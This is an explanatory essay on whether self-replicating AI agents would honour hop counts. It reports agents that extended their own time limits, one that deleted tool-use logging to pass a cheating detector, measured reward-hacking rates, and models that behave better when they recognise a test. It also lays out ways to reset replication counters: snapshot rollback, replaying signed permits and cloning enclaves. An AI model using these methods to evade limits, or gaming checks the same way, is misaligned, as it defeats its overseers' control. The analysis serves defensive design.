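A limited search of preprints and the web in October 2026 found no experiment that gave an AI agent a working hop count or generation counter and tested whether the agent respected it, though one may exist. To test this, researchers would need to give agents a working counter, vary how clearly they explained its purpose, and record from outside the agents how often they copied themselves when the counter was at zero.

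The closest studies measure other things, such as how malicious instructions spread from one AI agent to another, which is the subject of *AgentWorm* (2026). *AgentWorm* followed 90 chains for up to five hops, a cap set by the test rather than a limit carried by the worm. When the instructions travelled in fixed files or links, they stayed intact and the chains averaged more than four hops. When each agent had to restate them in its own words, they became vaguer and lost authority, so that an order from a coordinator might turn into a suggestion from a peer. A hop count written as a sentence in a prompt could decay the same way, even if no agent tried to remove it.

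*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) lists as a possible risk agents that ignore resource quotas or instructions not to proliferate. *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (2025), a study of 21 agents, put some of them in charge of a service that an outside process kept shutting down. One agent first tried to run more copies within the existing deployment and, when that failed, created a separate backup deployment. Neither paper describes a counter that passes from parent to copy, so these results are about the pressure to replicate and don't show how an agent would treat such a limit.

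Some harnesses already enforce depth limits. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) describes one in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which can start sub-agents to handle parts of a task. By default, sub-agents can be nested three layers deep, and at the limit the harness withholds the tool for creating more. *Recursive Agent Harnesses* (2026) describes a similar system with the same default depth. These limits do not rely on the model to stop itself, but they cover only agents created through the harness. An agent that could install a fresh harness elsewhere would start a new count there.

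*L3M* (2026), a design for agents that extend and improve themselves, goes further by keeping each agent's permissions in a ledger. When an agent asks to create another, the harness looks up the parent's permissions and refuses any request that exceeds them. The original grant comes from a human, and no agent can write it. Parents also have to lend each child some of their limited "fuel". A parent with 100 units could lend 60 to one child and 40 to another, but the harness would then refuse a third loan until the parent got some fuel back. If every child needs at least one unit, this limits the total number of agents running at once, which a hop count alone cannot do.

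## AI agents that changed their own time limits and logging during ordinary tasks

The Toronto worm edited its restrictions while trying to spread, so it may be a poor guide to how agents with harmless goals behave. Agents that write research code or solve programming problems are a better test, because nobody has told them to escape a limit or copy themselves. Some of them have still changed time limits, timers and logs that kept them from finishing a task.

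### Research code with a time limit

*The AI Scientist* (2024), a paper from the company Sakana AI, describes a system of the same name that automates machine learning research. A language model proposes an idea, edits a starting program to test it, runs the experiment and writes a paper about the results. The researchers limited how long each experiment could run. In some cases an experiment exceeded the limit, and the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiment faster.

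The limit applied to a single experiment, not the agent's lifetime, so it was not a time-to-live. The account of these attempts does not include how many there were or whether any of them gave an experiment more time. The system produced 412 ideas on just two of its research topics, so "some cases" could be a small share of the runs.

In another run, the system wrote code that relaunched itself, and the number of processes grew out of control until a person intervened. This case is the closest of these to replication, but the copies were processes on one machine, not new agents, and the incident looks more like a programming error than an attempt to spread. It suggests how a hop count could fail by accident. If a program sets its count to 5 in its first lines, every relaunch resets it to 5 unless the parent passes on the lower number.

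The same habit of editing whatever stopped the program was sometimes useful. The researchers had forgotten to create a results folder for one topic, and the system noticed and fixed the error in every run that produced a paper. Users want an agent to fix such mistakes, but extending a time limit is a similar edit to the same kind of file, so the agent needs some way to tell a mistake from a deliberate restriction. The researchers recommended strict sandboxing, including limits on storage and internet access, which would put the restrictions outside the code that the system edits.

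*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) presents 26 anecdotes of unexpected behaviour from across machine learning, 16 of them newly documented by the scientists involved. The collection is good evidence that such behaviour occurs in many kinds of system. It can't show how often, because stories like these get published for being surprising, and nobody counted the runs in which nothing surprising happened.

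### A log that the score depended on

The Darwin Gödel Machine improves a coding agent by having it rewrite its own code and scoring the new version on a set of tasks. According to the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), it keeps the resulting agents in an archive and branches new versions from them in a tree, so it can explore several lines of development in parallel.

The archive works much like a store of snapshots, so using it normally would reset any hop count in the agents' code and fork the agents.

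*Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) describes an experiment meant to stop agents from pretending to use tools. The underlying model sometimes wrote text that looked like a record of tool use when no tool had run. To catch this, the researchers had the software add special markers whenever a tool ran, then searched the model's own text for those markers. Any marker found there meant the model had faked a record.

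One variant, node 114, removed the logging of the markers, despite instructions not to change them. This left the detection function with nothing to find, so the variant scored highly without solving the problem. The same process of self-modification also produced node 96, which partly solved the problem without cheating and whose ancestors had improved the logging so that it caught more fake records.

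The agent didn't need to change the detection function because it could remove the records the function relied on. Tamper detection for a hop count would fail the same way if a self-replicating agent could edit the log of its copies.

A search of this kind can also remove a limit without any agent being inclined to cheat. It tries many changes, and if it favours high-scoring agents as parents, a change that happens to disable a check can spread through the population. For self-replicating agents, the number of copies acts as the score. An agent with a broken hop count can make more copies than one with a working count, and its descendants may inherit the fault.

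### How often models interfere with the measurement

Systematic tests give a better idea of frequency than anecdotes do. Most of them measure reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in the test instead of doing the task. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's o3 on two collections of tasks in software and AI research and reported the results in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025).

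| Tasks | Runs | Runs with reward hacking |
|---|---|---|
| HCAST, whole collection | 1,087 | 8 (0.7%) |
| RE-Bench, whole collection | 128 | 39 (30%) |
| RE-Bench: write a faster low-level routine | 24 | 6 (25%) |
| RE-Bench: build a system for coding contests | 28 | 12 (43%) |
| RE-Bench: speed up a training script | 21 | 21 (100%) |

In some of the hacks on the first RE-Bench task listed, the model overwrote the timer that measured its program, which is very close to editing a time limit. On the training script, o3 computed the answer in advance and stored it, which made the script appear very fast.

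METR suggests the rate was so much higher on RE-Bench because the model could see the whole scoring function there, though the tasks were also harder and the harness was different. The Darwin Gödel Machine paper likewise reports more cheating when the checking functions were not hidden. A hop count in an agent's own files would usually be just as visible.

Misunderstanding doesn't explain all of this. After o3 produced one such plan, METR asked it ten times whether the plan followed the user's intention, and it answered no every time. But on some other tasks, it reliably judged its hack to be acceptable. METR knew of only one comparable case among the people who had attempted its tasks, even though higher scores could earn them more money. On rare occasions people did start their clocks late, an easier way to beat a time limit that wasn't available to the models.

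A year later, METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on more than 100 coding tasks (the count is from Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*). METR gave no percentage, but it detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness. METR estimates the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. For Sol, the estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. Excluding the runs with cheating gave 71 hours, but left no data for several of the longer tasks because Sol had cheated in every attempt at them. METR considered none of these estimates robust.

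Newer models differ widely. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports rates from the security company Gray Swan, which tested models in 25 scenarios. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* gives results from CheatBench, a benchmark by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes an unfinished benchmark that provides a third set of results.

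| Model | Gray Swan | CheatBench | peralice's benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | – | – |
| Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% | – | about 10% |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% | 11% | about 30% |
| xAI's Grok | 50.9% (version 4.7) | 78% | – |
| Google's Gemini | 62.8% (version 3.8 Flash) | 75% | – |

Opus 5.5 cheated in 4%, 11% or about 30% of cases depending on who tested it, so none of these figures is the model's general rate. The rankings of models look more consistent across tests. Grok does badly in both tests that include it, and *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found the highest rates in the earlier Grok 4 across eight settings.

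### Why an agent might change a limit

Reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high reward. If a model can pass a training task by altering the test, training can teach it to do so. METR points out that models receive no reward for their scores in its evaluations, so models that alter tests there probably learned the habit in training.

A limit stored in a file the agent can edit is one more obstacle to a rewarded result. When an experiment takes too long, the agent may find it easier to raise the limit, which takes one edit, than to speed up the experiment. It can do this without objecting to the limit or wanting more freedom.

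This explanation also predicts that an agent will leave a limit alone when the limit doesn't get in the way of its task. An agent with five hops remaining, working on a task that needs no copies, has no reason to change its counter. Months of good behaviour then would be weak evidence of what the agent would do if it had no hops left and could finish its task sooner by making another copy. None of the cases here tested that situation. The agents changed time limits, logs and scoring code, and a model might treat a rule against replication as more serious.

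Some evidence suggests that agents' motives are usually this narrow. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises a study of the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. On hard tasks, these agents routinely deceived people or went beyond what their users had authorised, to finish the task or appear to finish it. But outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power. That is reassuring about deliberate proliferation, but an agent might still reset a hop count just to get a task done.

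The measured rates also depend on a model's inclination to cheat and its ability to do so. When METR inspected o3's runs by hand, it found many failed attempts at reward hacking, so a count of successful hacks would understate the model's inclination. A model that never finds the timer will look honest whether or not it would have changed the timer. A more capable model may therefore cheat more often without being more inclined to.

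Some violations may be accidents rather than signs of an inclination to break rules. In one METR task, the instructions allowed only certain operations, but models often used others. METR left the task out of its count because it couldn't tell whether the models had broken the rule to score higher or had forgotten it.

### Whether clear instructions help

METR tried adding instructions to the training-script task, with 20 runs for each wording. The model planned to cheat in 80% of runs, both with the original prompt and when also asked not to cheat. The rate was 70% when the prompt asked it not to "reward hack" and 95% when the prompt asked it to use only methods the designer probably intended. A difference of 10 percentage points is two runs, so the experiment shows no clear benefit from any wording.

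A larger and more recent experiment had more encouraging results. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks under three prompts, for a total of 1,518 runs. The strictest prompt, which listed the prohibited behaviours and warned that cheating would mean automatic failure, reduced the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%. Eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and four cheated more often when told not to. The remaining cheating also shifted from searching the web for answers towards probing the test infrastructure. These were hacking exercises, in which unusual methods might reasonably seem acceptable, so the rates may be higher than in other kinds of work.

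Designers who use a carried hop count should therefore explain in the agent's instructions what the count is for and which edits they forbid. This takes little effort and could make a large difference in a population of agents. In the earlier example, where each full tree ends in 243 agents, the population keeps growing on average if more than about 0.4% of those agents reset their counters. Suppose that 1% would do so without clear instructions, and that instructions cut resets by the same proportion as in Kouremetis's experiment. The rate would fall to about 0.26%, and each tree would lead to 0.6 new trees instead of 2.4, so the population would eventually stop growing. If the rate started at 10%, the same reduction would still leave each tree leading to about six new ones, and the population would keep growing.

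Nobody has measured the real rate of resets. Even the lowest cheating rate in the table above, 0.8%, is twice the threshold in this example, but it covers other kinds of cheating and is not direct evidence about counter resets.

Agents may also misbehave more in ordinary work than in testing. In one of peralice's test environments, Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began by saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative. But if newer models behave better when they recognise a test, an agent could respect its hop count in every evaluation and researchers still wouldn't know whether it does so when it sees no sign of a test.

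## The iPhone 5c passcode counter: resetting a count by restoring saved memory

An agent that restores an earlier snapshot gets its old hop count back without finding or editing the number. Skorobogatov (2016), in *The bumpy road towards iPhone 5c NAND mirroring*, showed how this works on a phone that limits wrong passcode guesses.

### Why the phone counted guesses

A four-digit passcode has only 10,000 possible values, so a computer could try them all quickly if nothing slowed it down. The iPhone 5c forced every guess to go through the phone itself. It calculated the key to the user's data from the passcode and a secret number that was built into its main processor and that no software could read. Copying the phone's storage to a faster computer didn't help, because that computer would lack the secret number.

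The phone also counted consecutive wrong guesses. After five, it made the user wait about 5 seconds, and further wrong guesses raised the wait to 1 minute, then 5, 15 and finally 60 minutes. At one guess an hour, trying every code would take more than a year. Owners could set the phone to erase its data after ten wrong guesses.

The record of wrong guesses had to survive a restart, or anyone could have cleared it by switching the phone off and on. The phone kept it in NAND flash memory, which holds its contents without power. The flash memory was on a separate chip from the processor and also held the operating system and the user's files. Anyone who could reach the chip could copy its contents and later write them back.

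### Restoring the chip

Skorobogatov removed the flash chip from a phone and rewired both so that he could move the chip between the phone and a test board. He backed up the chip's contents, put the chip back and entered six wrong passcodes, which triggered the phone's one-minute wait. He switched the phone off, moved the chip to the board and restored the backup. When he returned the chip to the phone, he had another six guesses.

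His software compared the chip with the backup and rewrote the blocks that had changed. He didn't need to know which block held the count or how the phone recorded it, so encrypting or signing the count would have made no difference.

Each cycle took about 90 seconds, including the restart. Skorobogatov later made working clones of the chip, which allowed him to restore one while the phone was using another. His first clones had failed because the chip had hidden pages that an ordinary copy missed. He calculated these maximum times:

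| Method | Time per six guesses | All four-digit codes | All six-digit codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restoring the original chip | 90 seconds | about 40 hours | the chip would probably wear out first |
| Switching between clones | 45 seconds | about 20 hours | about 3 months |

The parts cost less than $100. Six months earlier, FBI director James Comey had said this technique didn't work, when asked about an iPhone 5c the FBI had recovered from a terrorism suspect. The FBI got into that phone another way.

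The clones are an example of forking, since each started with the same six unused guesses. They only doubled the speed, because a single processor still had to check every guess. Copies of a software agent don't have to share a processor, so they could all use their allowances at the same time.

### Why every restored run has the same allowance

As with the phone, any counter can be reset if someone can save and restore all the state in which records are kept. Every run from the saved state starts with the same count, so a check of that count gives the same result on the hundredth run as on the first. Only information from outside the saved state can distinguish one run from another.

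Suppose an agent has three hops left, and every agent may make only one copy. Someone saves a snapshot of the agent before it copies itself. The agent then makes its copy, that copy makes a second, and the second makes a third.

| Event | Hops left for the latest agent | Copies made so far |
|---|---|---|
| Snapshot saved | 3 | 0 |
| First copy | 2 | 1 |
| Second copy | 1 | 2 |
| Third copy | 0 | 3 |
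| Snapshot restored | 3 | 3 |
| Three more copies in succession | 0 | 6 |

With *r* restorations, the agents can make 3(*r* + 1) copies, not counting the restored agents. A hundred restorations would allow 303 copies, even though no chain would exceed three hops.

This can happen even if the agent is trying to obey its limit. The restored agent's memory ends at the snapshot, so it has no record of the three copies already running elsewhere. It could find them only by looking outside its own files.

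Many agent systems can already save and restore an agent's state, because restarting a long task after a failure wastes the work already done. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) examined 12 such systems in *Safe to Resume?* and described five in detail. LangGraph and CrewAI save an agent's messages and progress, while Hermes and Cline mainly save its project files. E2B saves a whole running machine, including its memory, and developers can start several machines from one snapshot.

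The effect of a restore on a hop count therefore depends on where the count is stored. In Cline, for example, users can restore the project files without restoring the task history. A count in a project file could return to three while the agent still had a record of making its copies. A restore doesn't undo the agent's effects on the outside world in any of these systems, so any copies on other machines would keep running.

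### Moving the phone's count out of reach

Apple fixed this weakness by keeping the count out of the main flash memory. According to Apple's *The Secure Enclave*, newer iPhones have a separate security processor with its own small storage chip. In devices first released in autumn 2020 or later, this chip contains a "counter lockbox", which holds the number of passcode attempts, the maximum allowed and information needed to unlock the user's data.

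The storage chip raises the count before checking each passcode guess. If the new count exceeds the maximum, the chip erases the lockbox, which makes the data permanently unreadable. Otherwise, it checks the guess. If the guess is correct, the chip releases the secret needed to decrypt the data and resets the count to zero.

Restoring the main flash memory does not change this count. Cutting the power after a wrong guess should not help either, because the count has already gone up. An attacker also cannot skip the check, because the data stay encrypted without the secret. The Toronto worm's permission service lacked this last protection.

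Some earlier models used a simpler storage chip that also connected only to the security processor but had no dedicated security hardware or counter lockboxes. Protection against someone who opened the phone therefore depended more on how hard it was to reach and rewrite that chip.

### Transit cards with unused one-way memory

In September 2012, Corey Benninger and Max Sobell of the security company Intrepidus Group demonstrated a similar reset on disposable fare cards from San Francisco and New Jersey. Computerworld's *Android NFC hack enables travelers to ride US subways for free* describes their phone app, which could save the data from a card with, say, ten rides and write it back once the traveller had used them. The phone could read and rewrite the card wirelessly, so the traveller, unlike Skorobogatov, didn't have to take anything apart.

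Infosecurity Magazine's *US disposable subway fare cards could be used ‘endlessly’* explains that the cards were meant to work without a central server. The balance on the card was therefore the only record of remaining rides, so the gates could not check it against anything else.

The cards already had memory that could have prevented this, made up of one-way bits that a card reader could turn on but never off. A transit system could have turned on one bit for each ride and programmed its gates to refuse a card once ten were on. Restoring the old data would then have left the used bits on. Benninger and Sobell found that neither system used these bits, although Softpedia's *This is possible because of a vulnerability in transit system access cards* (2012) reports that the transit companies had known about the problem since 2011.

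Newer cards in the same family make one-way counting easier. *Inside the tiny chip that powers Montreal subway tickets* (2024) describes a chip with three 24-bit counters that card readers can raise but not lower. Each can count to more than 16 million.

But a counter designed to be one-way may still be resettable. In 2021 the security company Quarkslab reported resetting counters of this type to zero, despite a feature designed to protect them when a write is interrupted. The manufacturer, NXP, confirmed the vulnerability and published ways to reduce the risk. Quarkslab thought the one-way bits would be much harder to reset, and that an attack would probably clear only a few of them. A designer who moves a hop count into special hardware therefore relies on that hardware to resist the same kind of attack.

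### Virtual machines that repeat "fresh" values

Virtual machines make restoring easier still, because the entire state of a simulated computer is a set of files. In *When Virtual is Harder than Real* (2005), Garfinkel and Rosenblum pointed out that the history of such a machine is a tree, since people can run it again from any saved point. They warned that restoring a machine does not erase what outsiders have learned from it. For example, some systems accept each password only once. If an eavesdropper records a password and someone then restores the machine to a point before the password was used, the eavesdropper can log in with it.

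Garfinkel and Rosenblum also predicted problems with random values. Secure communication often depends on a program choosing a new random number and using it only once. If a snapshot contains a number that the program has chosen but not yet used, every run from that snapshot may use that same number.

Ristenpart and Yilek (2010), in *When Good Randomness Goes Bad*, found this fault in widely used software. They opened a web browser in a virtual machine, saved a snapshot and visited a secure website. They then restored the snapshot and visited a different one. In all three trials on both Windows and Linux, Firefox sent both sites the same secret, which should have been new each time, unless the user had moved the mouse enough to supply new randomness. Either site could have worked out the keys protecting the browser's connection to the other. Some other browsers never sent the same secret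 to both sites.

The results for web servers were more serious. If a server signs two different messages with the same random value, an attacker can calculate its secret signing key and impersonate the server. Ristenpart and Yilek restored a server five times in each of six set-ups and compared every pair of runs. With the VirtualBox software, all ten pairs repeated the value. With VMware, between zero and six of the ten pairs did, depending on the set-up.

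The server mixed the current time into its random values, which should have made the runs differ, but a restored machine often began answering requests before correcting its clock. An expiry date could fail in the same interval, because an agent that checked the date only when it resumed might read the time of the snapshot and keep running past its limit.

Requesting a new random value from the operating system just before use does not fully solve the problem, because the snapshot includes the operating system too. A follow-up, *Not-So-Random Numbers in Virtualized Linux and the Whirlwind RNG* (2014), reports that Linux's own generator sometimes produced the same bits after every restore. Ristenpart and Yilek suggested taking randomness from hardware or another source outside the virtual machine.

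### A count that partners remember

Some company networks have had the same problem with a counter. In Microsoft's Active Directory, servers called domain controllers store user accounts and passwords and share changes with one another. Each server numbers its changes in increasing order so that the others can tell which ones they have already received. Microsoft's *Safely virtualizing Active Directory Domain Services (AD DS)* explains that restoring a server from a saved snapshot returns its count to an earlier number. The server then reuses old numbers for new changes, and the other servers ignore those changes because they have already seen the numbers. A new password may therefore work on one server but not on the others.

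The partners may detect the rollback when a server sends a number they have already acknowledged. But detection is unreliable, and by then some changes may have gone missing. Since Windows Server 2012, domain controllers can instead use an identifier supplied by the hypervisor that runs the virtual machine. The hypervisor changes the identifier when someone applies a snapshot. The server compares it with the one in its own database and, if they differ, adopts a new identity so that its partners do not treat new changes as old ones.

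This repair leaves the server's count inside the snapshot but puts evidence of the restore outside it, so it works only if the hypervisor detects the restore. *Cases where VM-GenerationID doesn’t help make Active Directory virtualization-safe, Part 1* (2013) describes how an administrator can shut down the virtual machine and replace its disk file with an older copy. The hypervisor does not detect this as a restore, so the identifier stays the same and the old problem returns. A counter on an agent's host would have a similar weakness if the agent, or anyone helping it, could also restore the host's storage.

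### Agents that can restore themselves

The iPhone's passcode counter restrained an outsider, who had to open the phone, detach a chip glued to the circuit board and work out an undocumented way of communicating with it. By contrast, a self-replicating agent's hop count is meant to restrain the agent itself, which may already have access to the files that store the count.

Such an agent could save its own files while it had three hops left and later start a new instance from them. It would need permission to read the files, somewhere to keep the copy and a way to launch the instance, which are much the same abilities it needs to replicate.

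An agent restored from a snapshot would normally lose whatever it had learned since the snapshot was taken. But it could first save its recent notes somewhere else and give them to the restored instance, which would then have the new memories and the old hop count. The phone's attacker did not have this problem, because he only needed to remember which passcodes he had tried.

An operator can make it harder for the agent to restore itself by keeping snapshots where the agent cannot read them and letting only the operator restore them. This doesn't work on machines the agent has set up itself, and it doesn't stop the operator from accidentally resetting the count when recovering from a crash.

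A record kept outside the agent's saved state works in both situations if the agent cannot proceed without checking it. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) found in *ACRFence* that restoring an agent also restored a single-use approval it had already used, and that a service rejected the approval only if the service kept its own record of used approvals.

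## Intel SGX and sealed state: why signed counters can be replayed

Intel SGX is a set of processor features that protects part of a program from all other software on the computer, including the operating system. It makes both a stored count and the check that reads it very hard to edit, but someone can still reset the count by restoring old data, as happened with the iPhone's passcode counter.

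### What a signature proves

To sign a message digitally, the signer uses a secret key to calculate a signature from it. Anyone can then use the matching public key to check who signed the message and that nobody has altered it. An old message still passes this check, just as a signed bank statement from March is still genuine in June, even if the account is now empty.

Suppose an agent's maker replaces the hop count with signed permits, where T5 means five hops left and T0 means none. Several cloud companies hold the signing key and act as verifiers, renting out a machine for a new copy only if the parent presents a valid permit. Each permit is meant to allow only one copy. When the original agent presents T5, the verifier checks the signature and gives the new copy T4. That copy can present T4 to make a copy with T3, and so on down to T0.

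An agent with T2 cannot change the 2 to a 5, because the signature would no longer match. But copies often inherit their parents' files, so this agent may also have the old T5. If it presents T5, the signature is valid and the verifier gives the new copy T4. This starts a chain of up to five more copies, whereas T2 would have allowed two. The agent can also present T5 again later, since using a permit doesn't change it.

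Verifiers can stop this by giving each permit a serial number and keeping a list of those already used, but the check can fail if the verifiers don't communicate. Suppose someone runs two agents from one snapshot, and both hold the same unused T3. One presents it to a verifier in Canada and the other to a verifier in Finland. Neither verifier has T3 on its list, so both allow a copy. They could discover the double use by comparing records later, as in the offline electronic cash covered in the next section, but by then both copies would exist.

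### Lowering a count without a signing key

An agent with no verifier to contact would have to sign the next permit itself, so it would need the signing key. With that key, it could sign a new T5 and wouldn't need to save an old one.

A hash chain lets an agent lower its count without a signing key. It relies on a one-way hash function, a calculation that is easy to do but that nobody has a practical way to reverse. The maker chooses a long random value, V5, and applies the function *H* repeatedly:

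V4 = *H*(V5), V3 = *H*(V4), V2 = *H*(V3), V1 = *H*(V2), V0 = *H*(V1)

The maker publishes V0 and gives V5 to the original agent. An agent holding V3 can calculate V2 and pass it to its copy, but the copy cannot work backwards to V3. To check V2, anyone can apply the function twice and compare the result with V0.

This protection fails if an ancestor helps. Any ancestor that kept V5 can send it to a later copy, and a parent can pass on its own V3 instead of calculating V2 from it. Copies of one agent are likely to act alike, so a copy that seeks more hops may well have ancestors that will supply them. The chain is more useful against an outsider, since someone who steals an agent holding only V1 cannot use it to obtain V5.

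### A protected program with an unprotected disk

SGX lets a program create an enclave, an area of memory that only the enclave's own code can read or change, even if other software has administrator rights. The processor can also sign a statement identifying the code in an enclave, a process called attestation, so that a remote server can check the code before sending it any secrets.

In the Intel white paper *Trusted Time and Monotonic Counters with Intel Software Guard Extensions Platform Services*, Cen and Zhang give the example of a media licence that expires on a set date or allows a fixed number of plays. These limits closely resemble an expiry date and a hop count for a self-replicating agent. The Toronto worm used administrator rights to edit a list and remove a check, but those rights would not have let it change the list or the check inside an enclave.

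An enclave loses the contents of its memory when the computer shuts down. To keep data, the enclave seals it, which means encrypting it with a key that only the same enclave code on the same processor can obtain, and gives the sealed file to the operating system to store. The enclave can detect any alteration to the file, but the operating system controls which version it returns, and an old, unaltered version still decrypts and passes the check.

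*ROTE* (Matetic, Ahmed and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the problem with an enclave that protects a bank account holding 300. The account's owner sends 100 to one person and 200 to another, which empties it. He then restarts the enclave and supplies the first sealed file, which restores the balance to 300. He sends 100 to a third person and has paid out 400 in total. The enclave can't detect this by itself, because the processor keeps no record for it between runs. An agent that controlled the operating system could reset a sealed hop count the same way.

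*Memoir* (Parno, Lorch and colleagues, 2011) calls this a rollback attack and distinguishes it from an ordinary replay, in which someone sends an old message to a recipient whose own records are intact. A verifier can detect a replayed permit by checking a list of used permits, but only if nobody can roll back the list.

### Counters outside the enclave

SGX has no persistent counter or clock of its own. On some computers, Intel supplied both through a separate security engine with protected storage. An enclave can use the engine's monotonic counter to reject old files.

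1. Before saving a new state, the enclave raises the counter, say from 7 to 8.
2. It seals the new state together with the number 8.
3. After a restart, it opens the file that the operating system supplies and compares the file's number with the counter.
4. If they differ, it refuses to continue.

The file sealed with a 7 is still genuine, but the enclave now rejects it.

Matetic and colleagues found that raising Intel's counter took 80 to 250 milliseconds and that its memory wore out after about 1.05 million writes. An enclave that saved its state four times a second would reach that limit in about three days, or in two years if it saved once a minute. The Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip found in many computers, is another option, but according to Parno and colleagues, its specification required it to support only one counter increase every five seconds.

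These drawbacks are serious for a busy database but hardly matter for a hop count, which changes only when an agent makes a copy. At one copy an hour, 1.05 million writes would last about 120 years.

Losing the counter is a bigger problem. Matetic and colleagues found that reinstalling Intel's software or removing a battery inside the computer deleted all the counters. Cen and Zhang advise developers to plan for such losses. If the enclave creates a new counter, an agent can reset its limit by causing a loss. If the enclave refuses to continue, a dead battery can disable an agent that did not cause the loss. The enclave should probably block further copies until a person has investigated.

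The engine's clock counted seconds from a reference point and did not give the calendar date, so an enclave with an expiry date had to get the date from a trusted server. This avoided relying, as Stuxnet did, on whatever date the infected computer reported.

Intel removed SGX monotonic counters from all Linux systems starting with version 2.9 of its development kit, according to its article *Unable to find Alternatives to Monotonic Counter Application Programming Interfaces (APIs)*, last reviewed in 2021. *The Real Menace of Cloning Attacks on SGX Applications* (Briongos, Karame and colleagues, 2026) reports that hardware monotonic counters are not available for SGX in the cloud.

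### Recovering from crashes without allowing rollbacks

A plain counter can also lock out an honest user after a crash. If the computer fails after the enclave has raised the counter to 8 but before it has saved the new file, the newest file still contains a 7. The enclave will then reject every saved file and can never resume. Accepting the previous file would solve this, but then an agent could fake a crash after each copy and get its hop back.

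Memoir, which Parno and colleagues built around a TPM, solves the problem by replacing the counter with a summary of all the requests the program has received. After each request, the program combines the previous summary with the new request and hashes them:

new summary = *H*(previous summary, new request)

The TPM stores the latest summary. After a crash, the user supplies the previous saved state and the last request. The program hashes that request with the summary from the saved state. If the result matches the one in the TPM, the program can safely repeat the request. The program must be deterministic, so that the same state and request always produce the same result.

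For example, an agent might get permission to copy itself to machine B and then fake a crash. Under Memoir, the agent could only repeat that request, not replace it with a request for machine C. The permission would also have to name machine B, because otherwise the agent could use it on another machine.

Memoir updates the summary before it carries out a request, much as Apple's newer storage chip raises its count before checking a passcode. Otherwise, an attacker could guess the result from how long the program took and cut the power before the attempt was recorded.

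The basic version writes to the TPM's non-volatile memory on every request. That memory can handle about 100,000 writes, so one write a second would wear it out in less than 28 hours. A faster version writes only twice each time the computer starts, which Parno and colleagues estimate would let the memory last more than 136 years. But it needs a backup power supply so it can store the summary if the power fails.

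This record is in one machine's chip, so it limits only the protected program on that machine. A copy on another machine would need a protected program with its own record, and the parent's program would have to send it the lower hop count. Memoir's procedure for software upgrades suggests a safe way to do this. The old program checks the new one's identity, then encrypts its own state so that only the new one can read it. The parent's program could use the same steps to pass on a hop count of 2 instead of 3.

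### Storing the count on other machines

In ROTE, a group of machines store one another's counts, so no enclave has to rely on a single machine's counter. Whenever an enclave saves its state, it sends the new count to enclaves on the other machines. After a restart, it retrieves the count from them and rejects any sealed file that doesn't match. On a fast local network, this added 1 to 2 milliseconds to each save, far less than Intel's counter took.

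The group has to cope with machines that are switched off or under an attacker's control. If up to *u* machines may be unavailable and *f* may give false answers, the group needs

*n* = *f* + 2*u* + 1

machines. The enclave waits for *n* − *u* machines to store each new count, and after a restart it waits for answers from *n* − *u* machines. At least *n* − 2*u* machines, or *f* + 1, must be in both sets. Since at most *f* give false answers, at least one honest machine reports the latest count. To tolerate one unavailable and one dishonest machine, the group needs four machines.

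An attacker can still roll back the count by resetting the entire group to its initial state. This is a particular risk with a self-replicating agent, because it could control every machine in a group that runs its own copies. To prevent this, at least some of the machines would have to belong to people or organisations whose systems the agent could not restart.

An attacker might also create two separate groups at the start and show each a different history. According to *No Forking Way* (Briongos and Soriente, 2023), ROTE relies on a trusted administrator to prevent this.

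Other designs keep the record elsewhere. In *Rollback and Forking Detection for Trusted Execution Environments using Lightweight Collective Memory* (2017), Brandenburger, Cachin and colleagues spread it among the enclave's clients, who can together detect a rollback. In *Nimble*, Angel, Basu and colleagues use a cloud service with an append-only ledger, which accepts new entries but doesn't allow changes to old ones.

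### Clones that use the same current count

A counter that blocks old files may still let two enclaves use the newest file at the same time. SGX doesn't limit how many enclaves an operating system can start from the same code, and all the copies on one machine can open the same sealed files.

Suppose the counter is at 8, and the newest file also contains an 8 and shows one hop remaining. An agent starts two enclaves from this file. Each checks that the numbers match and continues. If both allow a copy before either saves its new state, the agent gets two copies from one hop. If the agent ran the enclaves one after the other, the hop would already be used up when the second one started.

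The enclave could prevent this by raising the counter and checking the result before it allows each copy. One enclave would raise the counter from 8 to 9 and continue. The other would get 10 instead of the expected 9 and refuse the copy. Briongos and colleagues likewise warn that enclaves remain vulnerable to cloning if developers don't put protections in the right places.

Briongos and Soriente examined 72 SGX applications and found that cloning could defeat the security of 14 of them.

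| Protection against rollback and cloning | Applications vulnerable to cloning |
|---|---|
| None | 11 |
| Monotonic counter against rollback | 3 |

Other researchers had found that BI-SGX, one of the three, was vulnerable to rollback and proposed a monotonic counter as a fix, but cloning still worked against the version with the counter. The 72 applications came from curated lists of SGX projects and papers, and the analysis excluded projects without documentation. The result shows that designers often overlook cloning, but the share of vulnerable products in everyday use could be quite different.

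An application called Proof of Luck prevents cloning by reserving all of the machine's monotonic counters when it starts. A clone can't start because no counters remain, but neither can any other application that needs one.

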